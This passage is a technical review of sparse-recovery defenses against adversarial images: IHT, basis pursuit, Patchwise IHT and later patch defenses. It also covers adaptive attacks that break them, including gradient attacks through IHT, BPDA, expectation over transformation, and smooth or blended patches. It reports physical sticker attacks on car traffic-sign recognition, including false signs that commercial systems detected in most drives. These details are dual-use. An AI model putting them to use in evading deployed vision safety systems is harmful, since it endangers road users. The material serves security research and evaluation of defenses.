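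The attack is also easier to undo than its perfect success rate suggests. It keeps discarding altered pixels until the remaining ones can no longer fool the network, so the image it returns is usually close to the decision boundary. A repair that removes only part of the damage may therefore restore the correct label. An attacker who expected a repair could keep more of the altered pixels so that the image lies further from the boundary.

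### Why digits are harder to repair

Bafna and colleagues don't explain why digits recovered so much less well than clothes. The Carlini–Wagner attack may have changed more pixels in digits, but that can't fully explain the gap, because digits also recovered less well under JSMA at equal budgets.

A more likely cause is the shape of the images. A digit is a thin bright stroke on black, with sharp edges that 40 waves describe badly. IHT treats the pixels the waves fit worst as the damaged ones, so real edge pixels can take some of the t places on the list that should go to altered pixels. A shirt or a bag is mostly one broad area, where a stray bright pixel stands out. A few pixels can also complete a loop or extend a stroke, making a digit look a little like another one. Carlini and Wagner note that their ℓ0 changes to digits are visible, and suggest that the worst case may be a 7 altered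 to pass as a 6.

The network's loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the right label, shows the same pattern. On digits under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the repair made 72.8% of the labels right, but the average loss fell only from 0.115 to 0.095. If the 27.2% that stayed wrong account for nearly all of the remaining loss, their average loss was about three times the average for attacked digits before the repair. The repair apparently corrected most of the narrow mistakes and turned some others into confident ones. On clothes, the loss fell from 0.140 to 0.040, close to the clean value of 0.035.

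The tests also lack a control for projection alone. Bafna and colleagues compared clean, attacked and repaired images, but they didn't report results for projecting the attacked image to its k largest coefficients without the recovery step. Projection alone can remove some of the damage when pixels have limited brightness, so part of the improvement in the table may come from projection rather than recovery.

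### Basis pursuit for waves and pixels

IHT needs both k and t in advance. Basis pursuit, the method behind the face recognition system, needs neither. Dhaliwal and Hambrook applied it to the stacked matrix of waves and pixels. The algorithm looks for the coefficients x̂ and the corruption e that minimize

‖x̂‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ subject to ‖y − F⁻¹x̂ − e‖₂ ≤ η.

The face system required an exact fit, but here the fit may miss by a length of up to η because a real image has a tail. To ensure that the true answer is among the candidates, the defender must set η to at least the length of the tail. That length varies between images, so the defender has to estimate it from clean examples. Basis pursuit therefore removes the need to guess about the attacker, but not the need to guess about the image.

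The 16-pixel image from the discussion of IHT illustrates the method. Its true flat coefficient is 16, so every pixel was originally 4, and the attacker has added 100 to one pixel. We set η = 0 because this image has no tail. The true explanation has an ℓ1 norm of 16 + 100 = 116. Treating the whole received image as damage gives 15 × 4 + 104 = 164. Treating it all as waves gives 41 for the flat wave and 25 for each of the other fifteen, or 416 in total.

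Small departures from the true values also increase the sum of absolute values that basis pursuit minimizes. If we lower the flat coefficient by a small amount a, every pixel of the wave picture drops by a/4, and e has to make up the difference at all 16 pixels. The wave's part of the sum falls by a, but the pixels' part rises by 4a. If we raise the coefficient by a, the wave's part rises by a and the clean pixels' part by 15a/4, while the damaged pixel's part falls by only a/4. One can check that no combination of the other waves gives a smaller sum, so basis pursuit returns exactly 16 and 100. IHT only approaches these values round by round.

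On the image with coefficients of 16 and 15, where IHT kept alternating between two pictures, basis pursuit with η = 0 recovers both waves and the damaged pixel exactly. A defender who wants a single coefficient can pick the larger one after the damage is removed.

### A guarantee for basis pursuit

Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove an error bound for basis pursuit against ℓ0 attacks. The proof is based on the objective value of a wrong answer, whereas the proof for IHT is based on how the error shrinks over the iterations.

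Let v be the difference between the answer that basis pursuit returns and the true stacked list [x̂ₖ; e]. Split v into v_in, its entries at the k + t positions where the true list may be nonzero, and v_out, the rest. The returned answer costs no more than the truth. Anything it adds at the outside positions it must save at the inside ones, so

‖v_out‖₁ ≤ ‖v_in‖₁.

Next comes the small overlap between waves and pixels. Let δ = √(ckt/n), as before, and let β = √(c·max(k, t)/n). No wave or pixel outside the true positions can overlap with the picture made by v_in by more than β‖v_in‖₂. Entries outside can therefore cancel entries inside only if there are a lot of them:

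(1 − δ)·‖v_in‖₂ ≤ β‖v_out‖₁ + √(1 + δ)·‖Mv‖₂,

where M is the stacked matrix. The last length is at most 2‖r‖ if η = ‖r‖, because both answers fit the received image to within the length of the tail r.

Finally, v_in has at most k + t nonzero entries, so ‖v_in‖₁ is at most √(k + t) times ‖v_in‖₂. Putting the three inequalities together gives

‖v_out‖₁ ≤ θ‖v_out‖₁ + (a multiple of ‖r‖), with θ = β√(k + t)/(1 − δ).

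If θ is below 1, we can move its term to the left and get a limit on the outside entries, and then on the whole of v. Written out, the condition is

√(c(k + t)·max(k, t)/n) + √(ckt/n) < 1,

and the distance between the recovered coefficients and x̂ₖ is then at most

2γ·(1 + √(k + t)/(1 − θ)·(1 + β/(1 − δ)))·‖r‖, with γ = √(1 + δ)/(1 − δ).

The bound doesn't contain the size of the corruption. For an exactly sparse image, r is zero and the recovery is perfect.

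Dhaliwal and Hambrook tested recovery on MNIST with k = t = 8. With n = 784 and c = 2, δ = 0.404, β = 0.143 and θ = 0.959, so the condition for basis pursuit holds, though only just. IHT's condition fails, since kt is 64 and the limit is 14.5. Because 1 − θ appears in a denominator of the basis pursuit bound, the theorem allows an error of about 480 times the length of the tail. The table shows this factor as k and t grow together, again for an MNIST image and c = 2.

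| k = t | IHT: error bound, in tails | Basis pursuit: error bound, in tails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 4 | not covered | 16 |
| 6 | not covered | 38 |
| 7 | not covered | 75 |
| 8 | not covered | 480 |
| 9 | not covered | not covered |

A factor of 480 is useless in practice, because a blank image would meet the same bound for any handwritten digit. At k = t = 4 the factor is 16, which is still large for a digit represented by four waves. For the two-dimensional DCT, where c is 4, the condition already fails at k = t = 6.

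Basis pursuit's advantage over IHT also depends on k and t being similar. IHT's condition involves only the product kt, whereas basis pursuit's contains (k + t)·max(k, t), which is large whenever either number is. For one changed pixel in an MNIST image, basis pursuit allows 15 coefficients with c = 2 and 10 with c = 4, against 14 and 7 for IHT. In larger images, IHT allows more. At 125 × 125 pixels with one changed pixel and c = 2, its limit is 289 coefficients, against 79 for basis pursuit. This case is more relevant because defenders usually want to keep many coefficients and expect few changed pixels. However, these limits are only what the two proofs guarantee, and basis pursuit may well recover images beyond its limit.

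### One pixel, and more than one

Dhaliwal and Hambrook tested recovery on the same attacks as the 2018 paper and added the one-pixel attack. On enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, the one-pixel attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and recovery raised it to 71.8%. This attack fails on many photographs, so the 0% presumably means that they kept only those on which it succeeded.

This is the only one of their tests against attacks that a guarantee can cover. It meets IHT's condition if c = 2 and the attacker changes one pixel per colour channel after the enlargement, but even then the guarantee allows an error of about 81 times the tail. Basis pursuit's guarantee doesn't cover the test, because the 275 coefficients kept are more than three times its limit. So the theorem doesn't really explain the 71.8%, although it comes closer to doing so here than in the other tests.

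Neither guarantee covers their tests with JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 attack. On MNIST, their 2019 preprint reports an accuracy after recovery of 67.4% for JSMA and 55.9% for Carlini–Wagner. Bafna and colleagues had reported a much higher 72.8% against Carlini–Wagner in 2018. The lower figure suggests that the 2018 result for digits, already the weakest in that paper, wasn't just bad luck, though the two teams' set-ups differed too much to show that one method is worse.

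IHT needs only two fast transforms per round and is clearly faster than basis pursuit. Basis pursuit is a convex optimization problem in 2n unknowns, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 31,250 for each colour channel of an enlarged photograph. A solver built on the same fast transforms needs about as much computation per step as IHT, but it usually takes many more steps, and a general-purpose solver is slower still. The extra time is a real drawback for a classifier that has to repair every image before classifying it.

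The abstract of the final version, Dhaliwal and Hambrook's *Compressive Recovery Defense* (2020), nevertheless names basis pursuit as the algorithm for ℓ0 attacks and no longer mentions IHT. It also assigns basis pursuit to ℓ2 attacks and a third algorithm, the Dantzig selector, to ℓ∞ attacks. The defender now has to know which kind of attack has taken place before choosing how to repair the image.

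### Letting a bandit choose the algorithm

Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021), in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, proposed to make that choice automatically. They borrowed a method from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts, sometimes trying new machines and sometimes using the best one so far. Here the machines are four recovery methods. The default is CoSaMP, a greedy algorithm. The other three are versions of basis pursuit with different amounts of slack, one meant for ℓ0 attacks, one for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and one for ℓ∞ attacks.

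For each image, the scheme starts by giving every method the same score. It draws a method at random, runs it, and subtracts the repaired image from the received one to get the residual. The method's score goes up if the residual fits the kind of attack the method is meant for, and down otherwise. A residual is attributed to an ℓ0 attack if it has a large norm but few large entries, fewer than 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. The probability of drawing a method grows exponentially with its score, except in a fixed share of draws, 7% for MNIST and 45% for CIFAR-10, that do not depend on the scores.

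The loop ends early if one method's probability passes 0.8 or if the residual becomes very small. The first condition can't be met on CIFAR-10 because 45% of the draws are spread evenly over four methods, which limits any method's probability to 0.55 + 0.45/4, or about 0.66. When the loop ends, the scheme picks the method with the highest score, or CoSaMP if no score is positive.

All four recovery methods keep the largest coefficients of the damaged image and differ in how much they shrink them. They are this similar because Gupta and colleagues model the attack as a change to the image's frequency coefficients, y = F⁻¹(x̂ + e), and leave out the identity matrix that represents changed pixels. The remaining matrix, F⁻¹, is square and orthonormal, which makes recovery simple. CoSaMP finds the k largest coefficients of the received image in its first round and does not change them afterwards,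 so it is equivalent to sparse projection. Basis pursuit moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and drops those that reach it. The scheme then keeps the k largest that remain.

In the 16-pixel example, where the received image has a flat coefficient of 41 and the clean one has 16, CoSaMP would return 41. The basis pursuit versions would return a smaller value, but the reduction depends on the chosen slack, not on which pixel the attacker changed. The paper's theorems have a similar weakness, because the error they permit grows with the size of the corruption. Their conditions always hold, since an orthonormal matrix trivially satisfies the restricted isometry property. For ℓ0 attacks, the paper also assumes that each changed coefficient changes only slightly, on the grounds that the attack should stay invisible. A few-pixel attacker faces no such limit, and changing a few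 pixels usually affects nearly every coefficient.

Gupta and colleagues kept 80 coefficients for MNIST and 300 per channel for CIFAR-10, and trained on compressed and reconstructed images. Against JSMA with 20 changed pixels, the defense raised MNIST accuracy from 0% to 94.9% on 1,000 test images. With 35 changed pixels, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 12.4% to 71.6% on 250 test images. Accuracy on clean images was 98.45% for MNIST and 84.41% for CIFAR-10.

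These figures come close to providing the control that the 2018 experiments lacked. A defense that in effect only projects and shrinks restored almost all of the accuracy lost to JSMA on digits. Against an attacker who doesn't expect the defense, compression may therefore account for much of the benefit that Bafna and colleagues credited to recovery. However, Gupta and colleagues state that they limited all their attacks on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, to changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. If that limit applied to JSMA too, the evidence is less certain, because their attacker was weaker than one who can set a pixel to any value, and projection works best against small changes.

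Their comparison with earlier defenses also needs care. They list 90.8% for the 2018 defense, its result on digits at 20 pixels, but the attack there had reduced accuracy only to 57.5%, not to 0%. They list 55.9% for Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defense against JSMA on MNIST, but that number matches the 2019 result for the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the JSMA figure is 67.4%. On CIFAR-10 their lead over the same defense is 71.6% to 67.3%, within the sampling error of a test on 250 images.

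Gupta and colleagues argue that choosing the algorithm at random makes their defense hard to reverse-engineer. But an attacker who wants to control the repaired image mainly needs to know which waves the defense will keep, and those are the ones with the largest coefficients in the image the attacker submits, whichever method the bandit picks.

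## A sticker on ImageNet photographs

In their last experiment, Bafna and colleagues switched from images of digits and clothes to ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, and attacked them with the toaster patch. The original defense doesn't work there. The patch covers about 5,000 pixels, too many for the recovery theorem to hold even for an image made of one wave. Large photographs are also less sparse in frequency than small images, so the defender would need a large k when t is already large.

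A network trained on projected photographs would lose too much accuracy, because projection discards waves containing detail needed for classification. Bafna and colleagues therefore used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier trained on ordinary photographs. It wasn't trained on the compressed pictures that IHT returns, so the repair has to leave most of the photograph unchanged.

### Searching for the block

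The new algorithm, Patchwise IHT, relies on the changed pixels being close together. It tries every position in the photograph where a block of damage could be. For each position it runs IHT, but the corruption estimate e contains all the differences inside the block and none outside it, instead of the t largest differences anywhere. The algorithm then picks the block for which the remaining image, y − e, is sparsest in frequency.

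When e is confined to a block, the algorithm fits k waves to the whole image, replaces the block with what those waves predict, and fits again. Inside the block, e is y − F⁻¹x̂, so y − e is the predicted image F⁻¹x̂. Outside the block, e is zero, so y − e is the received photograph in full detail.

For example, suppose a 4 × 4 image has brightness 4 everywhere except one 2 × 2 corner, where a sticker sets it to 12. We use the Hadamard basis and k = 1. The average brightness is 6, so the approximation using only the flat wave is 6 at every pixel. If the algorithm is testing the corner with the sticker, it repaints that corner with 6. Repeated repainting lowers the average to 4.5, then 4.125, and eventually 4, leaving an even grey with no tail. If the algorithm is testing a clean corner, the sticker stays in the image. The repainted corner settles at about 6.7, and the image has a tail of length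 13. Comparing the tails therefore identifies the corner with the sticker.

The formal listing in the longer version of the paper doesn't match this description. Its line for updating e keeps the t largest differences anywhere in the image, regardless of the block, so the loop would repeat the same calculation for every block. A later line compares candidates by Euclidean norm, although according to the text, the algorithm should choose the sparsest image. The norm doesn't measure sparsity, since (5, 0, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) have the same norm. The listing provides no way to prefer one block over another, so the published results presumably come from a program that follows the text.

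The recovery theorem gives no guarantee for either version. Bafna and colleagues say that recovering the image isn't possible in this setting and that the algorithm focuses on detecting where the damage is. The task is then to locate the patch and fill the hole. The search can pick the wrong block, and even in the right one the waves can only extend the surrounding picture, so they can't restore an object that the sticker hides.

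### Seven hundred photographs

Bafna and colleagues tested 700 random ImageNet photographs.

| | Original | With patch | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label ranked first (top-1) | 76.4% | 12.0% | 59.7% |
| Correct label in the top five | 92.3% | 63.9% | 80.4% |
| "Toaster" ranked first | 0% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| "Toaster" in the top five | 1.0% | 99.0% | 7.4% |

The repair restored about three quarters of the lost top-1 accuracy. It was even better at removing the attacker's label, so the search must have found at least part of the patch in most photographs. However, wrong labels other than "toaster" rose from 23.6% of the top predictions for the original photographs to 35.6% after the repair. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable because the patch hid the object. Others may come from the filling, or from a search that removed part of the object along with the patch. The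 published figures don't separate these causes.

The experiment also lacks a test on photographs without a patch. Patchwise IHT always repaints a block, because it picks the best candidate without checking whether the photograph contains a patch. A photograph of a bird against a clear sky is probably sparsest with the bird painted out. A defender who doesn't know which photographs an attacker has altered has to run the repair on all of them, so the accuracy on clean photographs matters as much as the 59.7%.

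### Why pixels that lie together are harder to separate

Correcting a large photograph block by block, as Bafna and colleagues suggested, works only if the attacker spreads the changes fairly evenly. A 224 × 224 photograph contains 784 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. If an attacker scattered 5,000 changes evenly, each block would contain six or seven, and IHT might still work in practice. A round sticker 80 pixels across, centred where four blocks meet, completely covers 60 blocks and partly covers 28 others. A completely covered block contains none of the original picture, so no algorithm that processes one block at a time can repair it.

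Working on the whole photograph avoids this problem but creates another, because a smooth sticker resembles a sum of a few waves. For example, a square sticker 80 pixels wide in the middle of the photograph might brighten every pixel it covers by the same amount. Nine of the 50,176 DCT waves then contain about 82% of the sticker's energy (its squared length). If the attacker scatters the same 6,400 changes at random, those nine waves contain only about 13%, nearly all in the flat wave. If each scattered change also brightens or darkens its pixel at random, the share drops to about 0.02%.

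The nine waves all have low frequency, as do most of the strong waves in a photograph. Ordinary IHT would therefore treat much of a smooth sticker as part of the picture. The waves would fit the sticker worst at its edges, so the algorithm could remove the outline and leave the interior.

Zhong and Liu therefore treat scattered and patch-like attacks as separate problems. They limit a scattered attack by the number of pixels and a patch-like attack by the number of groups, where a group is a set of pixels in a fixed pattern. Their attack can place several groups in one image. Patchwise IHT looks for only one block, so two smaller stickers far apart would violate its assumption.

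An attacker who knew about the search could also redesign the sticker. The search finds the toaster patch easily because the patch is colourful and full of sharp edges, so removing it makes the photograph much sparser. The attacker could penalize high frequencies while optimizing the patch. If the penalty makes the patch smoother than the object in the photograph, the search is likely to repaint the object and leave the patch in place, and the network would then do worse than with no defense.

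A conference reviewer of the paper by Bafna and colleagues similarly asked whether someone could design an input that Patchwise IHT would turn into the patched photograph. Another reviewer noticed large artifacts in the repaired example and suggested that an attacker might exploit them. The experiment tested neither idea, since it used a patch made without regard to the defense.

### Later ways to locate and repair

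Many later defenses follow the same two steps but replace the count of waves with a better model of what photographs look like. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes several ways of finding the patch, including looking for sharp changes in brightness, looking for high entropy (a measure of disorder), and using a network trained to outline patches. The defense then masks the region or fills it in.

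*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest successor to Patchwise IHT. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic images by removing noise step by step. DiffPAD shrinks the received photograph, has the diffusion model restore it to full size, and compares the result with the received version. The patch tends to change more than the rest of the image, because shrinking destroys fine adversarial patterns and the model replaces them with something more natural. A sliding window finds the square that changed most, and the model then fills it in. Like Patchwise IHT, DiffPAD assumes a single patch.

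*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It protects object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene. It covers the image with a checkerboard mask, has a diffusion model fill in the covered squares from the visible ones, and repeats this with the opposite squares, so the two passes regenerate the whole image. It then sorts the pixels into two clusters by how much they changed and replaces only the cluster that changed more. Since there are always two clusters, it replaces some pixels even in a clean image, but with plausible content, which should do less harm than a hole. Against patches meant to hide an object, DisPatch reached 89.3% on a standard score for detection accuracy. Against patches meant to create a false object, it lowered the attack's success rate to 24.8%. Ma and colleagues also report that it remained strongly robust when the attacker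 knew the defense.

Diffusion models are slow, and a car or security camera may have little computing power to spare. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) use a method that needs less computation and is closer to sparse projection. They cut the image into overlapping windows, flag windows whose statistical relation to their neighbours is unusual, and keep only the strongest components of each flagged window. Under strong attacks, including the toaster patch, this recovered up to 77% of a model's accuracy. They concede that adaptive attackers may reduce this gain. A smooth patch would be a natural choice, because it already consists of a few strong components and would pass through the last step almost unchanged.

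An independent comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defenses. Defenses with complex or random components did relatively well. DIFFender, which is based on a diffusion model, was harder to attack than a simpler generative defense, apparently because its randomness interferes with training the patch. If so, the result is weaker evidence of robustness, because a patch that is hard to train may still exist and a better attack could find it.

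Some patches get past these defenses without being designed against any particular one. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) build a patch that blends into the photograph. They place it where it strongly affects the classifier and where there is enough texture to hide changes. The patch starts as the original pixels, and the optimization penalizes visible differences and preserves the base colours. It covers 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the photograph, yet people in a small study picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time.

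Dutta and Zhang made patches that turned ResNet-50's prediction into "toaster", then passed the images through six defenses. The table gives the share of images that the network still labelled "toaster" afterwards.

| Defense | Conspicuous toaster patch | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi (high entropy) | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| SAC (trained to outline patches) | 2.7% | 100% |
| DIFFender (diffusion) | 35.5% | 99.8% |
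| DiffPAD (diffusion) | 33.2% | 98.6% |

All four defenses depend on the patch standing out in some way. Patchwise IHT wasn't among the six, but it has the same weakness. The blended patch can mislead it without being sparse in frequency. If the patch is about as busy as the pixels it replaces, removing it makes the photograph no sparser than removing the same area from a clean one would, so the search would tend to pick the busiest part of the scene.

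### Stickers in front of real cameras

A printed patch is less reliable than a digital one. Dutta and Zhang's blended patches succeeded more than 99% of the time when inserted into stored ImageNet images, but only 70% of the time on average when printed and photographed from different viewpoints.

Commercial cars are even harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested four production cars from 2023 and 2024 against three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the recognition system, including the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The researchers drove towards each sign at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres away. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign, car and source model (the model used to make the sticker), 28 failed on all three drives and two succeeded on all three, both with stop signs and the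 same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models other than the source model.

Part of the difference probably comes from the cars' memory. Three of the four stored a sign after it was visible for one second, and kept it for at least a minute after the researchers covered it. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work throughout the approach, because a single correct detection is enough to defeat it.

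Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, generated patterns that look like graffiti or logos but that a car detects as traffic signs. Two commercial systems displayed the false sign, a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning, in 97% of drives. The printed patterns stand alone by the road, so a defense has no real sign underneath to restore.

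Tests of defenses on real signs are still small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed bars were attached to a "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of it, and the sign was photographed from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. Versions trained with the proposed defense, which doesn't reconstruct the image, were correct in 12 of 16. The bars were designed against other, fixed models, so the result is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against an attacker who knows the defended classifier.

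These tests differ from the ℓ0 model in ways that help and hurt the defender. A real attacker must print one sticker in advance and can't adjust it to the light. In separate outdoor tests, the false stop sign of Ma, Wang and colleagues succeeded 85.4% of the time in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. Viewing angle changes the sticker's shape in the image, and distance changes its size. The sticker covers about 16 times as many pixels from 10 metres away as from 40, so no single t describes the attack.

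A block search also has to match the sticker's shape. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) presents patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign, and a square large enough to cover such a patch would also cover the whole sign. The researchers checked printed versions of the patches from several distances and angles.

A sticker can also alter pixels it doesn't cover. Blur mixes its edges with neighbouring pixels, and a bright sticker can make the camera darken the rest of the picture. Small changes of this kind add noise, as the tail does in the recovery problem.

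A count of changed pixels also doesn't reflect which pixels matter. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) points out that a small symbol at the centre determines a traffic sign's meaning, and that a mask large enough to cover a patch can hide that symbol completely. Even if a defense perfectly locates a sticker covering the first digit of a speed limit and fills the hole with a smooth background, the network still can't distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80.

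## The 2020 attack designed against the defense

An attacker who knows the defense can look for changes that survive the repair. In a review that NIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, published online, a reviewer pointed out that the theorem only shows that the defender can approximately recover the large coefficients, not that the network will label the repaired image correctly. The reviewer praised the idea but "would not be surprised if an attack is developed" that gets past it.

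After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer repeated the objection that recovery leaves a small error in every coefficient and that small errors everywhere are enough to fool a network. The objection holds even though the known attacks of that kind limit the change to each pixel, while the theorem limits the error in each coefficient. This is because F preserves Euclidean length and networks also have adversarial examples at a small Euclidean distance.

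In a 16-pixel example, every pixel has brightness 4 except one, which has brightness 6, and the defender again sets k = t = 1. The true flat coefficient is 16.5. On the clean image, IHT treats the bright pixel as damage and returns 16. The network labels an image "light" if its flat coefficient is above 15.75 and "dark" otherwise, so the clean image is "light" with or without the repair. The attacker now lowers one of the other pixels from 4 to 2.1. The defender can remove only one pixel, and IHT removes the bright one because it still fits the flat wave worst. The attacker's pixel remains, the flat coefficient settles at 15.49, and the label changes to "dark". The recovery error is only about 1, or half the length of the tail.

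### The authors' answers

Bafna and colleagues had anticipated such an attack in their paper and gave two reasons to doubt it would work. One was that their defense is not differentiable, so it was unclear how anyone would construct the attack. Carlini and Wagner's method, like most strong attacks, uses the gradient, the list of derivatives that measure how the network's output changes with each pixel. If the defense had no derivatives, the attacker couldn't calculate how a change to the received image affects the label.

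The other reason was the random starting values that Bafna and colleagues had suggested for IHT. They assumed that only a few adversarial examples lie within the recovery error, so an attacker who couldn't control the repaired image exactly would almost always miss them. They added that the recovery guarantee holds for any starting values, so the defender loses nothing by randomizing them. Randomizing also addressed another reviewer's worry that the algorithm always returns the same result for the same image.

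### Attacking the repair and the network together

Tramèr and colleagues included the defense among the thirteen they evaluated partly because few defenses against ℓ0 attacks existed. The defended system computes f(p(y)), where p is the repair, f is the network and y is the input image. The attacks in the 2018 tests searched for a y that f alone would mislabel, and the tests applied p only afterwards. They could therefore show whether p undoes changes chosen against f alone, but not whether other changes within the same budget would make f mislabel the image even after the repair.

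Tramèr and colleagues therefore used code from Bafna and colleagues to rewrite the repair as a differentiable layer in front of the network. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack on f(p(y)), so that every gradient passed through the repair. Their only change to the attack was to allow up to 500 steps of gradient descent before each decision about which pixels to freeze. The attack succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with the 15 they cite for an undefended network, so by this measure the defense gave no protection.

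The two numbers are only roughly comparable. A median of whole numbers can't be 14.8, so the figure is probably a mean. The attack on the defense was also untargeted, while Carlini and Wagner's average of 16 pixels on MNIST is for randomly chosen target labels, which are usually harder to reach. An untargeted attack on an undefended network might need fewer than 15 pixels, in which case the defense does make the attacker change more pixels. But Tramèr and colleagues could have made their attack stronger by targeting every wrong label in turn and keeping the best result. They chose a single untargeted run because it was ten times faster.

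The original claim still does not hold. If the typical image is misclassified after about 15 pixel changes, accuracy at that budget can't be much above one half, well below the 93.5% that Bafna and colleagues had measured on repaired digits after JSMA changed 15 pixels.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defenses. All but one team, which didn't reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

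### Gradients through the kept entries

IHT is not differentiable everywhere, as Bafna and colleagues correctly said. The thresholding step Hₖ jumps when the k-th largest entry and the next one swap places. Away from such ties, a small change to the input doesn't alter which entries Hₖ keeps and which it sets to zero, so the derivative is 1 for each kept entry and 0 for the rest. Everything else in IHT is addition, subtraction or multiplication by a fixed matrix. Standard software can therefore differentiate the whole loop automatically, as it does for the layers of a network.

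We can work out which pixels the gradient passes through. Let P be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coefficient that IHT keeps, and Q the corresponding matrix for the pixels that it flags as damaged. Once IHT has converged,

x̂ = PF(y − e) and e = Q(y − F⁻¹x̂).

If the attacker changes y by a small amount dy that leaves P and Q the same, the repaired coefficients change by

dx̂ = PF((I − Q)dy + QF⁻¹dx̂).

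The matrix I − Q sets dy to zero at the flagged pixels, so small changes there have no effect. Changes at all other pixels alter the kept coefficients. In an MNIST image with t = 30, the attacker therefore has useful gradients at 754 of the 784 pixels.

In the 16-pixel image with one bright pixel, the flat coefficient after convergence is 4/15 times the sum of the 15 unflagged pixels. Its derivative is therefore 4/15 with respect to each of those pixels and 0 with respect to the bright one. Lowering an unflagged pixel by 1.9 lowers the coefficient by 0.51, from 16 to 15.49, as the derivative predicts. The prediction fails if the attacker lowers the pixel too far. At 1.5, the pixel becomes the worst fit, so IHT removes it instead of the bright pixel, and the coefficient jumps to 16.53.

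Gradients don't reveal these jumps in advance, but an attacker can take small steps and check the label after each. Carlini and Wagner's method also helps because it begins with small changes to every pixel. The flagged list holds at most t pixels, so most of these initial changes pass through the repair. When the attack later discards pixels, it tends to keep those whose changes still affect the network after the repair. This probably explains why the attack needed no further adjustment.

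Selecting the largest entries can seriously obstruct gradients if a network does it often enough. Another of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, applies this operation to the output of whole layers throughout the network, so that a small change to the image switches many entries on and off. Its inventors intended this to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues broke it too, but they list it among the defenses that required a different optimization method, whereas ordinary gradients were enough to break the sparse-recovery defense.

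A defender could deliberately remove the derivatives, for instance by rounding the repaired image to a few brightness levels. Tramèr and colleagues leave this case as an exercise, but they describe a standard method for attacking such defenses, the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense to get its output, then substitutes a similar differentiable function when calculating the gradient. For a step that cleans up an image, the substitute is often the identity, which treats the cleaned image as the received one. Here, IHT without the rounding is a better substitute.

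### What a random start changes

Bafna and colleagues counted IHT's independence from its starting point as an advantage, but it also removes most of the randomness. If two runs on the same received image start from different values but keep the same coefficients and flag the same pixels, subtracting one run from the other cancels the received image and leaves only the difference between their estimates. Each round multiplies the length of this difference by at most √(ckt/n). If kt is small enough for the theorem to apply, this factor is well below 1, and the two runs soon give practically the same picture.

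In the earlier 16-pixel example, where the attacker raised one pixel from 4 to 104, this happens quickly. Suppose one run starts with a flat coefficient of 0 and another with 40. After two rounds they have 15 and 17.5, and after four, 15.94 and 16.09. The gap shrinks sixteenfold every two rounds and is below 0.001 after eight, so an attack planned for one starting value in effect works for all of them.

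Random starts can still matter when the two runs end with different sets of waves or pixels. This can happen when there are near-ties, or when k and t are outside the theorem's range, as they were in all the 2018 experiments with digits and clothes. But the argument that random starts do no harm relied on the theorem, so it doesn't apply in these cases. The defender would have to test whether the different repaired images are all good enough to classify.

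The assumption that adversarial examples are few is also doubtful. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so a confidently mislabelled image is surrounded by others that the network mislabels in the same way. The attacker can aim for the middle of such a region, so that small random shifts in the repaired image leave the wrong label unchanged.

If the shifts are larger, the attacker can average over them using expectation over transformation. This method runs the defense many times with different random values, calculates a gradient for each run and follows the average gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used it against a defense built from generative models. That defense classified each image with 10 random samples. They calculated their attack with 100 samples, and accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also broke ME-Net, which they describe as conceptually similar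 to the sparse-recovery defense but with added randomness.

Randomness can even create a weakness. The same generative defense mislabelled clean images by chance, with a probability of 5% to 10% on each attempt, so an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly only has to keep trying. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one wrong label in 50 attempts is 92%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about defenses more generally, and adds that randomness is often unnecessary for robustness. It recommends that anyone who uses a randomized defense also test a version without the randomness.

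However, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) reports that unpredictability made it harder to find changes that work whatever the random values are, although adaptive attacks still defeated all three randomized defenses it tested. Random starts might therefore make IHT harder to attack. Bafna and colleagues expected a much stronger effect, with the attack failing with high probability.

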